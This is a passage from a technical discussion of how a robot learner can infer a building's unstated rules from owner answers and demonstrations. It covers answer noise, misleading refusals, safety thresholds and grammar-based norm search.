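A testbed can answer queries from its list of planted rules, but people make mistakes. If an owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a yes-or-no question about a rule that is equally likely to hold or not yields 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. Asking again helps only if the errors are independent, and someone who has misunderstood the building's rules will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

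Refusals can also mislead. The calculation for the closed corridor assumed that the demonstrator would take any permitted route. If the demonstrator values the delivery at only 10, it will refuse to use the roof at a cost of 12, whether or not the roof is forbidden. The demonstration then yields only 1 bit, which is whether the dock is forbidden. A learner that doesn't know the value of the delivery might wrongly infer that the roof is forbidden too.

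A demonstration is more reliable than a question for rules that people follow but can't put into figures, such as the gap that drivers keep to other cars. A question may be more reliable for rules about emergencies, because staging a real emergency is dangerous. For example, the owner can probably say where a robot may go during a fire evacuation, or show it in a simulation.

Even routine requests can carry a risk. Qiu and colleagues allow GP-ACL to propose a starting position if its estimated chance of being safe is at least 55%, and they lower this threshold to 30% for some tasks. The published formula for this estimate appears to have the wrong sign. In a simulation, an unsafe starting position wastes a request. With real equipment, someone would have to check each proposed task first, which takes time and may reveal the rule before the demonstration begins.

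The hardest rules to find are those that nobody thinks to ask about, because a learner using information gain compares only the possibilities on its list. If the list contains bans on places but not on times, the learner will never ask whether it may drive through the corridor at night. Norm-identification techniques often need a complete list of possible norms in advance, according to *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021). Cranefield and Dhiman instead define a grammar that generates norms and search those norms at random, favouring ones that explain the observations. This covers many more rules than anyone could list, but it still excludes any that the grammar can't express.

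An open question such as "Is there anything else I shouldn't do?" may bring up a rule outside the list, but only if the owner remembers it, and the owner may never have considered a robot on the roof. A cautious owner considering this for the first time might say no. The robot should respect that answer, but it would be a new rule that may never have applied to the demonstrator.
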